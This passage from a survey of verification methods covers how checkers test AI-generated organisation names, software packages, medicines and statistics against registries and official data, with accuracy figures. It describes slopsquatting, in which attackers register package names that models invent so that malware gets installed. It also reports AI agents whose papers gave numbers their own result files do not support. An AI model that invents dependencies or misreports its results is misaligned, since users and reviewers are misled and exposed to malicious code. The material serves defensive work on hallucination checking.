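4. Discard candidates that are likely to be wrong, such as matches on very short names or on generic ones like "Department of Education".
5. Score the similarity of the remaining names, and choose the best candidate using the score and a few other rules.
6. Reject the candidate if its country conflicts with the one found in step 2.

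The matcher can return "no entry" at several of these points. Crossref added the country check after finding that many wrong links came from leaving it out.

Suppose now that the Northmoor Food Institute, the fictitious body in the food-waste paragraph, were real, and that a register held these four records:

| Record | Name | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| A | Northmoor Food Institute | British charity, abbreviated NFI; called the Northmoor Nutrition Centre until 2016 |
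| B | Northmoor Food Analytics Ltd | British company that A owns |
| C | Northmore Food Institute | Canadian research body, also abbreviated NFI |
| D | Northmoor Food Institute Ltd | Dormant British catering firm |

A report that mentions "the Northmoor Food Institute" should match record A. The Canadian rival's name differs by two edits in 22 letters, which makes it 91% similar, so a threshold of 90% would accept it if record A were missing. The catering firm, record D, is harder to distinguish because many matchers drop endings such as "Ltd" when they normalise a name, which makes records A and D identical. Only the context can then separate them, for example a sentence saying that the institute is a charity or has published research.

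The abbreviation "NFI" fits both A and C. If the report has already introduced it in brackets after the full name, the checker can use that name. Otherwise it can look for a country or a topic, and if it finds neither, it should leave the abbreviation unresolved. Crossref's filter for very short names would probably also leave it unresolved.

String similarity does little to match "Northmoor Nutrition Centre" to the current name, because the two share only their first word. The checker will find record A only if the register keeps former names. Otherwise, it will flag an accurate sentence about the centre's work in 2014.

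Northmoor Food Analytics has its own record. If it did not, the search would probably return the parent institute as the closest candidate. Crossref's more relaxed scoring sometimes accepts a parent organisation, which is reasonable for adding up research funding but risky for a checker, because an invented "Northmoor Food Robotics" could be matched to the parent's record in the same way.

Matchers for authors' affiliations routinely have this problem. ROR's *Announcing a new affiliation matching strategy* (2025) gives the example of an address that names a department and a school at the University of California, Irvine. ROR's older method split such addresses into pieces, searched for each, and failed on this one. The newer method runs a single search and correctly returns the university. But it would presumably also return the university for an invented department, since the department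 has no record of its own and the matcher is designed to ignore it. A match for an affiliation therefore shows only that the institution exists.

### How often "no entry" is wrong

ROR made single search its default method for matching affiliations in May 2026. ROR's *Default affiliation matching strategy is now single search* (2026) states that the method beats the older one on both precision and recall, but gives no figures. Crossref has used it to match 95 million affiliations, which shows that it is fast but not that it is accurate. ROR does publish test data, with varying levels of human review, so outsiders could measure the method's accuracy. OpenAlex also adopted the method, according to ROR's *Faster affiliation matching* (2025), so agreement between OpenAlex and ROR about an affiliation is not independent confirmation.

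The best available figures are for Crossref's funder matcher, which adapts the same method. Crossref staff labelled 3,505 funder names by hand and found at least one ROR record for 1,895 of them. The table gives precision and recall for the matcher's links, not for its "no entry" results.

| How Crossref scored the links | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every name counts equally | 93.7% | 60.2% |
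| Common names count more | 97.8% | 79.5% |
| Every name counts equally, acceptable alternatives allowed | 97.1% | 64.5% |
| Common names count more, acceptable alternatives allowed | 99.0% | 80.9% |

Crossref's headline result is the last row, which is good for a service that adds links to a database. The first row shows more about how reliable a "no entry" result is. Its counts imply that the matcher returned a record for about 1,275 names, of which 1,194 were correct, and "no entry" for the other 2,230. In total, 701 names had a ROR record but did not get the right one. At most 81 of these got a wrong record, so between 620 and 701 of the 2,230 "no entry" results (28–31%) were mistaken.

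The matcher was much better with names that really had no record. It correctly returned "no entry" for at least 95% of them.

All these names came from publishers' records of research funders, but a checker that flagged every "no entry" would have flagged 64% of them. If the names were all real, a failed search would multiply the odds that an organisation is invented by at most about 1.6, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.6%. The names were probably harder to match than usual, because Crossref favoured ones that often appear without an identifier. Crossref also set the matcher to avoid wrong links. A more lenient setting would raise fewer false alarms but accept more invented names.

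The same trade-off appears in research on historical and specialist texts. *DELICATE* (2025) describes a linker that matches names to Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. The linker rejects candidates that score below a fixed threshold, but the best threshold differed markedly between two datasets and was higher where more of the names had no Wikidata entry. Even at the best threshold, its F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for identifying names with no entry were relatively low. Letting a language model decide instead substantially improved the results on datasets with many missing entries.

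A simpler system can outperform a large language model, however. In *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025), the highest F1 score went to a system that returns "no entry" unless one candidate's score stands out from the others. The large language models tested scored lower, even though they could also answer that no suitable page existed. Rules based on name similarity worked less well than expected.

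These results concern real names missing from a list. They may differ for invented names, because a model tends to build these from common words and each may closely resemble several real names.

### What the lists of organisations leave out

In Crossref's sample, 1,610 names, or 46%, had no ROR record. Some of these gaps are deliberate. ROR's *General questions* defines research organisations broadly, including bodies that fund, manage or publish research as well as those that carry it out. But under ROR's *Requesting registry updates*, an organisation must be involved in research to be listed, so a bakery or a tenants' association will normally be absent. According to a leaflet from EIFL (2025), a non-profit that works with libraries, ROR also does not accept university faculties or other subunits, though a substantially independent institute may qualify. ROR publishes new releases about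 once a month, so organisations founded in the past few days will be missing too.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code used mainly in financial reporting. GLEIF, the foundation that runs the system, counts 3,390,204 records in its *LEI Data Quality Report July 2026* (2026). A firm usually gets a code because a regulator or a bank requires one. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report Q2 2026* (2026) attributes that quarter's growth in India, Latvia and Lithuania mainly to regulation. Many small firms never need a code, and an informal group with no legal status cannot get one.

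About 35% of the LEI records, or 1,187,480, have lapsed, meaning that nobody renewed the registration on time. The firm may still be trading, so a checker that ignores lapsed records will raise avoidable false alarms. Only 140,602 records, about 4%, include a relationship with a parent company. This limits the system's use for tracing subsidiaries, although many firms have no parent to report. GLEIF has also marked 6,466 records as duplicates. These counts do not show how accurately a checker can match names to the records.

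Wikidata has the widest scope of the three lists, covering companies, charities, bands, political movements and products. Its coverage depends on what volunteers choose to add and on whether public sources describe the subject, so small firms and local groups are often absent. The team that worked on chat messages did not try to link people's names to Wikipedia, because most of the people of interest to the investigation were not in it. Anyone can add a Wikidata entry, so it is weaker evidence that an organisation exists than an entry in a company register.

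A checker can reduce the gaps by choosing a list that suits the claim. For the Northmoor Food Institute, a charity register is a better first choice than any of these three. If the text gives a name but no country or type of organisation, the checker cannot tell which list should contain it, so failing to find it is weak evidence of an error.

### How often models invent software packages

Software packages are the best-measured kind of product. A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers usually install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Each name is unique within its registry and must match exactly, so looking one up needs no similarity threshold.

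Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models on popular Stack Overflow questions and on tasks that another model had written from descriptions of well-known packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The team collected package names from any install commands, then asked each model which packages its code needed and which the original task needed. A name counted as invented if it was missing from the PyPI or npm list of 10 January 2024.

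The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The team then reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A user who asks the model again may therefore get the same invented name.

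Those models are now old. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The table shows the share of package mentions that were invented.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% |
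| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% |

DeepSeek V3.2 is an open-weight model, so the old gap between commercial and open models has closed, at least for this one. Churilov concludes that the leading models of early 2026 were about as good as the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is loose because Churilov took names from install commands and the code itself, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models for a list. The prompts had also been public for over a year, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

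Rates are much higher for small models that can run on modest hardware. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight older open models with between one and eight billion parameters to recommend packages in four languages. Mistral 7B had the lowest rate of invented packages, at 16.1%, and the smallest Qwen model had the highest, at 47.9%. Prompts that contained a made-up package name raised the rates by up to 45 percentage points, so a user's mistake can lead a model to invent more.

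Djire and colleagues also gave the models relevant registry entries before they answered. This cut the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%, but in JavaScript it made seven of the eight models worse. A model's answer therefore still needs to be checked against the approved list, even if the model was given that list.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) used prompts from real conversations and found that 47 of the 403 distinct Python modules (12%) in five newer models' code were invented. This figure cannot be compared with Churilov's rates because it counts each module once, however often it appears. None of the modules that appeared in hundreds of code samples was invented, so counting every mention would give a lower figure.

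None of these tests let the models search the web or try to install the packages they suggested. A coding agent that runs the install command gets an error when a package does not exist, and can then correct itself.

### Real packages that a lookup misses

Churilov's earlier drafts used the simplest possible check, a comparison with package lists from 2025. For the final version, Churilov checked the names again in the live registries and removed several kinds of false alarm. Adding up the counts for the five models shows how accurate the simple check had been:

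| What the second check found | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | 6,363 | 80% |
| Correct import name of a real package | 906 | 11% |
| Name that no registry would accept | 305 | 4% |
| Package that already existed | 299 | 4% |
| Unclear | 75 | 1% |
| Other | 7 | 0.1% |

The simple check therefore had a precision of about 80%, and its largest source of error was import names. The name used to import a package in code can differ from the name used to install it. For example, a common image-processing package is installed as "opencv-python" but imported as "cv2", so a checker that looks up "cv2" in the registry is using the wrong name.

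Churilov used a published table of about 1,157 import names to avoid counting them as invented package names, but rarer import names still count as invented. If a model puts an import name in an install command, Churilov still treats it as suspect. The command would fetch whatever is registered under that exact name, so using the import name there is an error even though it would be correct elsewhere in the code.

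Built-in modules cause similar trouble. Modules such as "math" and "json" come with Python and have no PyPI entry. Djire and colleagues found that leaving them off the approved list raised the apparent rate of invention in Python from 24.7% to 32.3% under ordinary settings, so nearly a quarter of the flags would have been false. With one of the defences they tested, the error reached 9.4 percentage points. Churilov found no such cases, so the size of the problem seems to depend on how a tool collects its names.

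A checker that relies on an old list rejects newly published packages. Looking them up in the live registry solves this, but a researcher measuring a model also has to decide which date counts. Churilov asks whether the package existed when the model wrote its name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. This makes sense for a model working from memory, which could have produced the right name only by luck, but it would be wrong for a model with web search, which can read about a package published yesterday.

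A live registry can also fail to respond. Churilov used two query methods for each registry and repeated the checks at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four results agreed, and server errors counted as unknown. This distinguishes "unresolved" from "not checked" better than most of the reference checkers do.

Many companies keep private packages in their own registry, so a public lookup cannot tell a company's "billing-tools" package from an invented one. The checker needs access to the internal registry, or at least a list of its package names. The published rates don't cover private packages, since the prompts came from public questions and public packages.

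### When someone registers an invented name

Looking up a package name in its registry exposes an invented name only until someone registers it. PyPI and npm let anyone with an email address publish a package, and neither reviews first-time uploads. Someone who notices that models keep suggesting a non-existent package can publish harmful code under that name, and the next person to follow the suggestion will install it without an error. This practice has been called "slopsquatting" since April 2025, when Seth Larson suggested the word in a conversation recounted in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

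The lookup flags the name while it is unregistered and harmless, but accepts it once someone has registered it and made it dangerous. Spracklen and colleagues note that their own master lists may already have contained such packages, which would have made the models look slightly better than they were.

Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 names the five models had invented in April 2026, or about 1%, were in a registry by early November. At least one had carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, one of them openly a reservation, and nobody inspected the contents of the other 22. Researchers and security firms also reserve such names so that others can't take them, so a registration doesn't prove an attack.

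A list of names that all five models had invented was public by mistake for six months, which allowed Churilov to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. One of the 104 names on the current version of the list was registered in that time, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. However, the groups were small, and the main comparison could have detected a rise from 1% only if the rate had reached about 10%.

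Old malware may matter as much as new registrations. The models suggested at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware. Thirteen of these still had an entry on npm at the time, because npm had replaced the harmful package with a placeholder. A tool that checked only whether an entry existed would have accepted all 13.

A harmless package can also be the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper gave as examples of invented packages, and found all four on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats plain-text tables and was last updated in 2012, while the PDF tool is called "tabula-py". Similarly, an invented reference can have a working DOI that leads to another paper. The checker should therefore compare the package's description with the task, as well as looking up its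 name.

The registry holds other useful evidence, including the package's age, publisher and release history. Public databases list known malicious packages. None of this proves that a package is safe, but a package that appeared a week after models began to suggest it deserves a closer look. A company can avoid much of the problem by letting its programmers install only from an in-house list of reviewed packages, which outsiders cannot add to. The drawback is that someone has to review each new package before anyone can use it.

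### Medicines and shop catalogues

Medicines also need strict matching, but they have many more names than packages do. Prednisone and prednisolone are different drugs, although their names are 83% similar, while paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. A checker therefore needs to match names exactly against a vocabulary that lists synonyms and brand names. One example is the US National Library of Medicine's RxNorm, which covers medicines sold in the United States, so a brand sold only in India may have no match. A match shows that the medicine exists, but not that it treats the condition or that the stated dose is safe.

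A shop that uses a language model to recommend products can check each recommendation against its own catalogue. It can reject any product that is not listed, because the catalogue defines what the shop can supply. The safest design is to have the model return a product number with each name and then check that the two match, because a model may describe one size or version and link to another. The catalogue must also be current, or the checker will approve items that the shop has withdrawn.

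No single list of apps is complete. An app store lists only the apps its owner distributes, and a trade mark register omits unregistered names and includes some for products that never reached the market. The accuracy figures for packages do not apply to app names, because each package has exactly one name in its registry.

### Labelling names by web search

A checker can also search the web for each name instead of using a fixed list. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did this for long answers on topics such as medicine, law and biography. They had Claude Sonnet 4 pick out people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations, search for evidence on each, and label it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Claude occasionally labelled a phrase that was not in the answer, so the team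 discarded any label whose text did not exactly match the answer.

A person independently checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them. With so few labels, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a larger test, the team had a model rewrite passages from Wikipedia and insert 904 errors. The labelling caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

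A false-positive rate of 15.8% is high for everyday use. Only about 36% of flags would be correct if one name in ten were wrong, and about 5% if one in a hundred were. The team acknowledges that performance on real answers could be worse, because facts from Wikipedia are unusually easy to verify. The inserted errors included wrong dates, numbers and attributions, so the test does not measure recall separately for invented organisations or products.

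Some of the false positives may come from how the team combined the labels. They counted "insufficient information" as invented, which treats a small charity with no website like one that does not exist. Claude also had to judge whether each item was correct in its sentence, so a real institute credited with the wrong discovery could count as a hallucination. Keeping the three labels separate would give an editor more information.

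Obeso and colleagues used the labels mainly to train small classifiers, which use a model's internal activity to mark doubtful items as the model writes, without any search. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best classifier scored an invented item higher than a supported one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team tested the classifier against the same web-search labels, so the figure measures how well it reproduces those labels, including their mistakes.

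## Statistics

A figure such as 4.6% can't be looked up by itself, as a software package can in its registry, because it may appear thousands of times in official data, as an unemployment rate in one place and an inflation rate in another. Before searching the data, a checker has to turn the sentence containing the figure into a structured claim that specifies the measure, value, unit, population, place, period and source edition.

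Take the sentence "Unemployment in Estmark was 4.6% in May 2026", about a fictitious country:

| Field | In the sentence | What the checker still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Unemployment | Survey estimate or registered claimants; seasonally adjusted or not |
| Value | 4.6 | Nothing |
| Unit | % | Share of the labour force or of all adults |
| Population | Not stated | Everyone over 15, or only ages 15 to 64 |
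| Place | Estmark | Whether its overseas territories count |
| Period | May 2026 | The single month or a three-month average |
| Source edition | Not stated | First release or later revision |

Suppose that Estmark's statistics office publishes these series:

| Series | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey rate, seasonally adjusted | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Survey rate, unadjusted | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
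| Registered claimants | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The value 4.6% appears twice, as April's adjusted rate and as May's unadjusted rate. The sentence giving 4.6% for May is correct if the writer meant the unadjusted rate, but wrong if the writer meant the adjusted rate, the usual headline figure. A search for "4.6%" would find a match in both cases. A careful checker would report that the figure fits one definition but not the other.

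Filling in the fields is usually harder than comparing the values. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, concludes that the main difficulty with numerical claims is recovering the intended measure, not the arithmetic. It also finds no accepted way to express which period a claim like "unemployment is falling" covers, or which data revision should be used to check it. Test designers can avoid some of these problems by recording such details themselves. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a set of questions about Nigeria with British and American counterparts, records the issuing body, release and reference year for every answer.

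### Match rules

Once a claim and a record describe the same thing, the checker needs a rule for comparing their values. Solatorio (2025) defines four such rules in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*. Let *v* be the value in the text and *v*\* the value in the record.

- **Exact:** *v* = *v*\*.
- **Rounded:** *v* and *v*\* are equal after rounding both to *d* decimal places.
- **Alias:** *v* × *s* = *v*\*, where *s* is a permitted scale, such as 1,000 for "thousand".
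- **Tolerance:** |*v* − *v*\*| ≤ max(*δ*, *ρ*|*v*\*|), where *δ* is an absolute margin and *ρ* a relative one, and the text includes a word such as "about".

A fifth rule covers derived figures, which match if a stated formula gives the same result when applied to two or more records.

Exact matching rejects many correct figures, especially if the checker compares characters instead of quantities. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, had three models explain credit card recommendations using only an approved list of numbers. In 150 explanations per model, the checker counted 388 number errors for GPT-4o-mini, 182 for Llama 3.3 70B and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different, so some of the counted errors were correct numbers in another format. In a test on financial questions in *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026), literal matching rejected 33 of 153 answers that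 the source supported, a false-positive rate of 22%. Another 27 answers had the right number but cited the wrong evidence.

A checker could use a tolerance to allow for rounding differences. The tests in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), for example, allow a margin of 0.01, both absolute and relative. The table uses hypothetical figures to compare relative tolerances of 1% and 5% with a rule that rounds the record to the precision used in the text.

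| Record | Text | Is the text right? | Within 1% | Within 5% | Record rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 68,412,000 | 68.9 million | No | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Growth 1.26% | 1.3% | Yes | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Unemployment 4.8% | 4.6% | No | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Growth 5.7% | 6% | Yes, to the nearest whole number | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

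The wrong population differs from the record by only 0.7%, while the correctly rounded growth rate in the last row differs by 5.3%, so no single relative tolerance can accept the growth rate and reject the population.

Rounding the record works better, but Solatorio's rule rounds both numbers. With *d* = 0, a text that gives growth as 6.4% would match a record of 5.7%, because both round to 6. Rounding only the record, to as many decimal places as the text shows, avoids this. Even then, people may disagree about how much rounding is acceptable. In the paper's introduction, Solatorio calls "6%" a harmful deviation from Philippine growth of 5.7%, but later uses the same pair as an example that passes when the policy allows whole numbers.

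Derived figures add the problem of rounded inputs. Suppose that the fictitious fall of 23% in British food waste came from official totals of 8.1 million tonnes in 2015 and 6.2 million in 2022. The change is

100 × (6.2 − 8.1) / 8.1 = −23.5%,

which a writer might round to 23% or 24%. The totals are themselves rounded, so the true fall could be anywhere from 22.4% to 24.5%. A checker should calculate that range and accept any figure consistent with it. It also has to choose the right formula. A rise in unemployment from 4.6% to 4.8% is 0.2 percentage points but 4.3%, and a writer can easily give one as the other.

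### Chance matches

A large enough dataset contains almost any number. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place from 0.0 to 100.0. If a dataset holds *n* such percentages, spread evenly and independently, the probability that it contains a given made-up one is

1 − (1000/1001)^*n*.

This is 63% for 1,000 entries and over 99% for 5,000. Official collections are far larger. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) uses 434 tables, averaging 596,552 rows each, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Real figures are not evenly spread, but this makes little difference in tables that large.

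The best measurement of this problem comes from papers in which AI agents reported their own experiments. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the numbers in these papers to the agents' result files. A check that only looked for each value somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of the numbers that people had judged unsupported. When the team deliberately changed the numbers, 88% of the wrong values still matched something in the files.

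Their stricter checker takes these steps:

1. Find every entry that equals the number when rounded to the paper's precision.
2. Score the overlap between the words around the number and the labels of each entry. If *C* is the first set of words and *E* the second, the score is |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).
3. Repeat the search with up to ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
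4. Certify the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every decoy.

In one case, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting, not a result, and its score of 0.11 was too low for the checker to certify the number.

People judged that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified were traceable to the right result, so its certifications had a precision of 92%. However, it certified only about a third of all traceable numbers. An estimated 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another were also traceable, so an uncertified number is unresolved rather than false.

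Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the files but described something else, such as a standard deviation that the paper reported as a mean. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human judges, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7 of the 53. Among the numbers not used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were traceable.

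Official datasets also label their entries by country, year and measure, so the same approach could work there. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

### Google's Data Commons

Data Commons is Google's open collection of public statistics, with more than 250 billion data points from the United Nations, census bureaus, health agencies and others. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to connect it to a language model.

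In the first, retrieval interleaved generation, the model answers as usual but writes a short question beside each statistic, such as one asking for the unemployment rate in California. Software splits the question into a statistical variable, a place and attributes such as "ranking" or "change rate". It matches the variable by meaning and the place by name, then uses a query template to retrieve a value. The system shows the reader the model's figure beside the official one but does not check whether they match.

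The team fine-tuned two versions of Google's Gemma model, with 7 and 27 billion parameters, and tested them on 101 questions. Human evaluators checked each statistic for which Data Commons returned a value:

| Outcome | 7B model (366 statistics) | 27B model (114 statistics) |
|---|---|---|
| Data Commons value correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's value correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both correct | 2.2% | 9.7% |
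| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The retrieved value was right far more often than the model's, but it was still wrong or irrelevant in about four cases out of ten. Usually, Data Commons had returned a related statistic instead of the one requested (26.5% of cases for the smaller model and 21.1% for the larger). In about 7% of cases, the model had generated an irrelevant question.

The percentages imply that the larger model gave about 19 correct figures, and that about 8 of them appeared beside a wrong value from Data Commons. A checker that flags every disagreement would have flagged those 8, a false-positive rate of about 42%. Most of its flags would still have been right, but only because so many of the model's figures were wrong.

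Coverage was also poor. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that Data Commons returned a response to only 23–24% of the models' questions, although their counts (366 statistics from 793 questions, and 114 from 407) would give 46% and 28%. The main reason was missing data, and Data Commons has much less detail for other countries than for the United States.

The second method, retrieval-augmented generation, fetches the data first. A fine-tuned Gemma 2 model turns the user's question into several narrower ones, Data Commons returns tables, and Gemini 1.5 Pro writes an answer from those tables.

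| Result | With 9B question-writer | With 27B question-writer | Gemini 1.5 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers containing statistics | 24% | 29% | 9% |
| Statistics accurate | 98.6% of 210 | 98.9% of 190 | 39% of 28 |
| Inferences accurate | 71.9% of 82 | 76.4% of 123 | Not reported |
| Inferences incorrect | 6.1% | 19.5% | Not reported |
| Inferences unsubstantiated | 22.0% | 4.1% | Not reported |

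The figures near 99% measure how faithfully Gemini copied numbers from the tables it received, not whether those were the right tables, so they are not comparable with the 58% for the first method. The drop for inferences, such as which country ranks highest, suggests that a checker should treat comparisons as separate claims.

All these models are now old. Google has since concentrated on giving AI agents direct access to the data. It released a server for this purpose in September 2025, and its *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* gives a data agent built with the ONE Campaign as an example. In *Access public data insights faster*, Moscoe (2026) announced a version hosted on Google Cloud, so developers do not have to run their own. Easier access should lead to more lookups, but neither announcement reports new accuracy figures.

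### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, designed Proof-Carrying Numbers for the narrower problem of a model that receives the correct official figure but writes a different one. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* points out that a citation beside the figure does not prove that the source contains it.

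The protocol works like this:

1. The data source sends the model a record with an identifier, indicator, place, time, value and unit, plus details such as the dataset's version.
2. The model writes each number inside a tag that contains the record's identifier.
3. The software that displays the answer looks up the identifier and compares the two values under a match rule set in advance.
4. The number gets a check mark if it passes and a warning if it fails. A number without a tag gets no mark.

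The display software awards the marks, so a model cannot earn one by writing "verified" in its answer.

In Solatorio's demonstration, the question is about the Philippines' economic growth in 2024. The record contains 5.69201612823412, the model writes 5.69%, and the software shows a warning because the rule requires an exact match. If the rule had allowed rounding to two decimal places, 5.69% would have passed.

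In the same answer, growth "is projected to be" 5.69%, although the record does not mark the value as a projection. The protocol does not check such wording because it compares only the identifier and the value. A model could therefore put the Philippine figure in a sentence about Indonesia and still get a check mark. In the unemployment example, April's 4.6% could be reported as May's. The mark shows that the value belongs to a supplied record, but a reader has to confirm that the sentence describes that record correctly.

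Solatorio proves that every marked number satisfies the chosen rule, but reports no accuracy measurements. The protocol's usefulness depends on how often models add the tags, and the paper mentions only early experiments with "reasonable recall". Solatorio leaves derived figures, such as ratios and totals, to future work.

The World Bank has since implemented the protocol in software. Its code repository, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, has JavaScript and Python packages and a ready-made setup for Data360, the bank's data platform. The bank's *Data AI Chatbot* describes Data360 Chat, which can show users which numbers came from a traceable data request and which came from the model alone. The bank's documentation does not include data on how many numbers go untagged or how often a marked number appears in a misleading sentence.

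*RAGShield* (2026) uses fixed patterns to extract figures from government documents and compares them with a registry for the subject, partly because a language model may fail to notice that $15,500 differs from $15,000.

### Earlier claim-checking systems

Automated checking of figures is older than chatbots. ClaimBuster, from 2017, picked out claims worth fact-checking. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) cites research that found numerical data in over a third of such claims.

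Other tools check whether the numbers in a scientific paper are consistent with one another. Statcheck recalculated about 250,000 p-values from the test statistics printed beside them, and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The GRIM test, from 2017, checks for impossible averages. If 20 people give whole-number ratings, for example, their mean can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.48. Both tools work without an approved source list, but they can't detect a false figure that is consistent with the rest of the paper.

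TabFact, released in 2019, tests how well systems check claims against tables from Wikipedia. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) reports 94.3% accuracy on it, 5.6 percentage points above the previous best, for a system that also shows the database queries behind each verdict. But unlike a system checking claims against official statistics, a system tested on TabFact is given the right table with each claim, and that table is small enough for a model to read in full.

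### Recent benchmarks

Strong and Vlachos built TSVer from 304 real claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, and paired them with 400 annual data series from the website Our World in Data. A system must find the relevant series and years, then choose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct verdict for 63.57% of the claims and GPT-5.2 for 62.86%. The smallest Llama model tested was correct for 23.21%, partly because it retrieved more data than it could process.

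The leading scores are less impressive than they look, because 54% of the claims in the dataset are refuted and a system that always answered "refuted" would score about 54%. Gemini scored only 27.87 out of 100 on a separate measure of whether it had found the right series and years, so some of its correct verdicts were probably based on the wrong data.

*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger search. A model wrote 53,368 claims about 80 databases, and the average claim comes with 11 tables and 4.6 million records. No model can read that much at once, so models have to write programs that calculate the answer. More than half of the 30 models tested scored below 55%. They also struggled to recognise when a database could not settle a claim, as is the case for 45% of the claims in the benchmark. A model used as a checker may therefore return a confident verdict where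 it should report "unresolved".

CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking systems, gives participants written evidence instead of databases. In its 2025 task on numerical claims, participants received passages and had to judge each claim true, false or conflicting (*ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, 2025). The 2026 task covers English, Spanish and Arabic and also scores the reasons for each verdict (*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, 2026). The evidence in such tests may include articles published after the claim, which reveal the answer. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) introduces a dataset designed to prevent this.

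The TSVer and ClaimDB results predate the current generation of models, which may do considerably better. Both benchmarks measure verdicts on claims that people made or that a model wrote for the test, so they do not measure how well a checker catches the figures that models invent in ordinary use, or how many correct figures it flags. There are no large audits of statistics comparable to those of citations.

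### Revised, conflicting and missing figures

Statistics offices revise their figures as more data arrive. Suppose Estmark first put adjusted unemployment for May at 4.7% and raised it to 4.8% in August. A July article that gives 4.7% was accurate when it appeared, but a checker with only the latest edition would flag it. A checker that accepted every past edition would pass 4.7% even in an article written a year later. A better checker would keep dated editions, compare the text with the one current when it was written, and report a match to an outdated edition separately. Test designers face the same problem, and *VADE* (2026) tells its reviewers to check whether a question lacks a unique answer because it doesn't state which revision or rounding rule to use.

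The choice of end year can also change a verdict. One claim in TSVer is a 2021 statement by Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, about emissions and economic growth since 1990. Gemini used data up to 2019 and found support for the claim. The human annotators included 2020, when the pandemic changed the figures, and disagreed.

Official sources can also disagree. TSVer's data include tax revenue as a share of GDP from both the OECD and UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute. The checker should use whichever source the text cites. If the text cites neither, the checker should show both values, because choosing the value closer to the text's figure would hide the disagreement and choosing the other could cause a false alarm. Measures with similar names are also easy to confuse. For example, annual, cumulative and per-person carbon dioxide emissions are different series.

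Some figures come from reports that readers must pay for, such as market research. A checker without access to the report should return "not checked", even if it finds the figure on many websites. Websites that all copied the figure from the same press release count as one source. Someone with access to the report has to look up the figure and its definition.

A model can also credit a real organisation with a statistic it never published. Suppose a text cites Estmark's statistics office for the claim that 37% of office workers skip lunch. The office exists, and 37% is bound to appear somewhere in its data, so a checker that looked up the name and the number separately would report two matches. The checker needs to find a single record in which the office reports the share of office workers who skip lunch.

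Failing to find a statistic in a dataset is weak evidence that it was invented, because organisations publish some figures only in reports, speeches and press releases. Asking the organisation's press office may settle the matter faster than searching more databases.

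## When the source exists but does not support the claim

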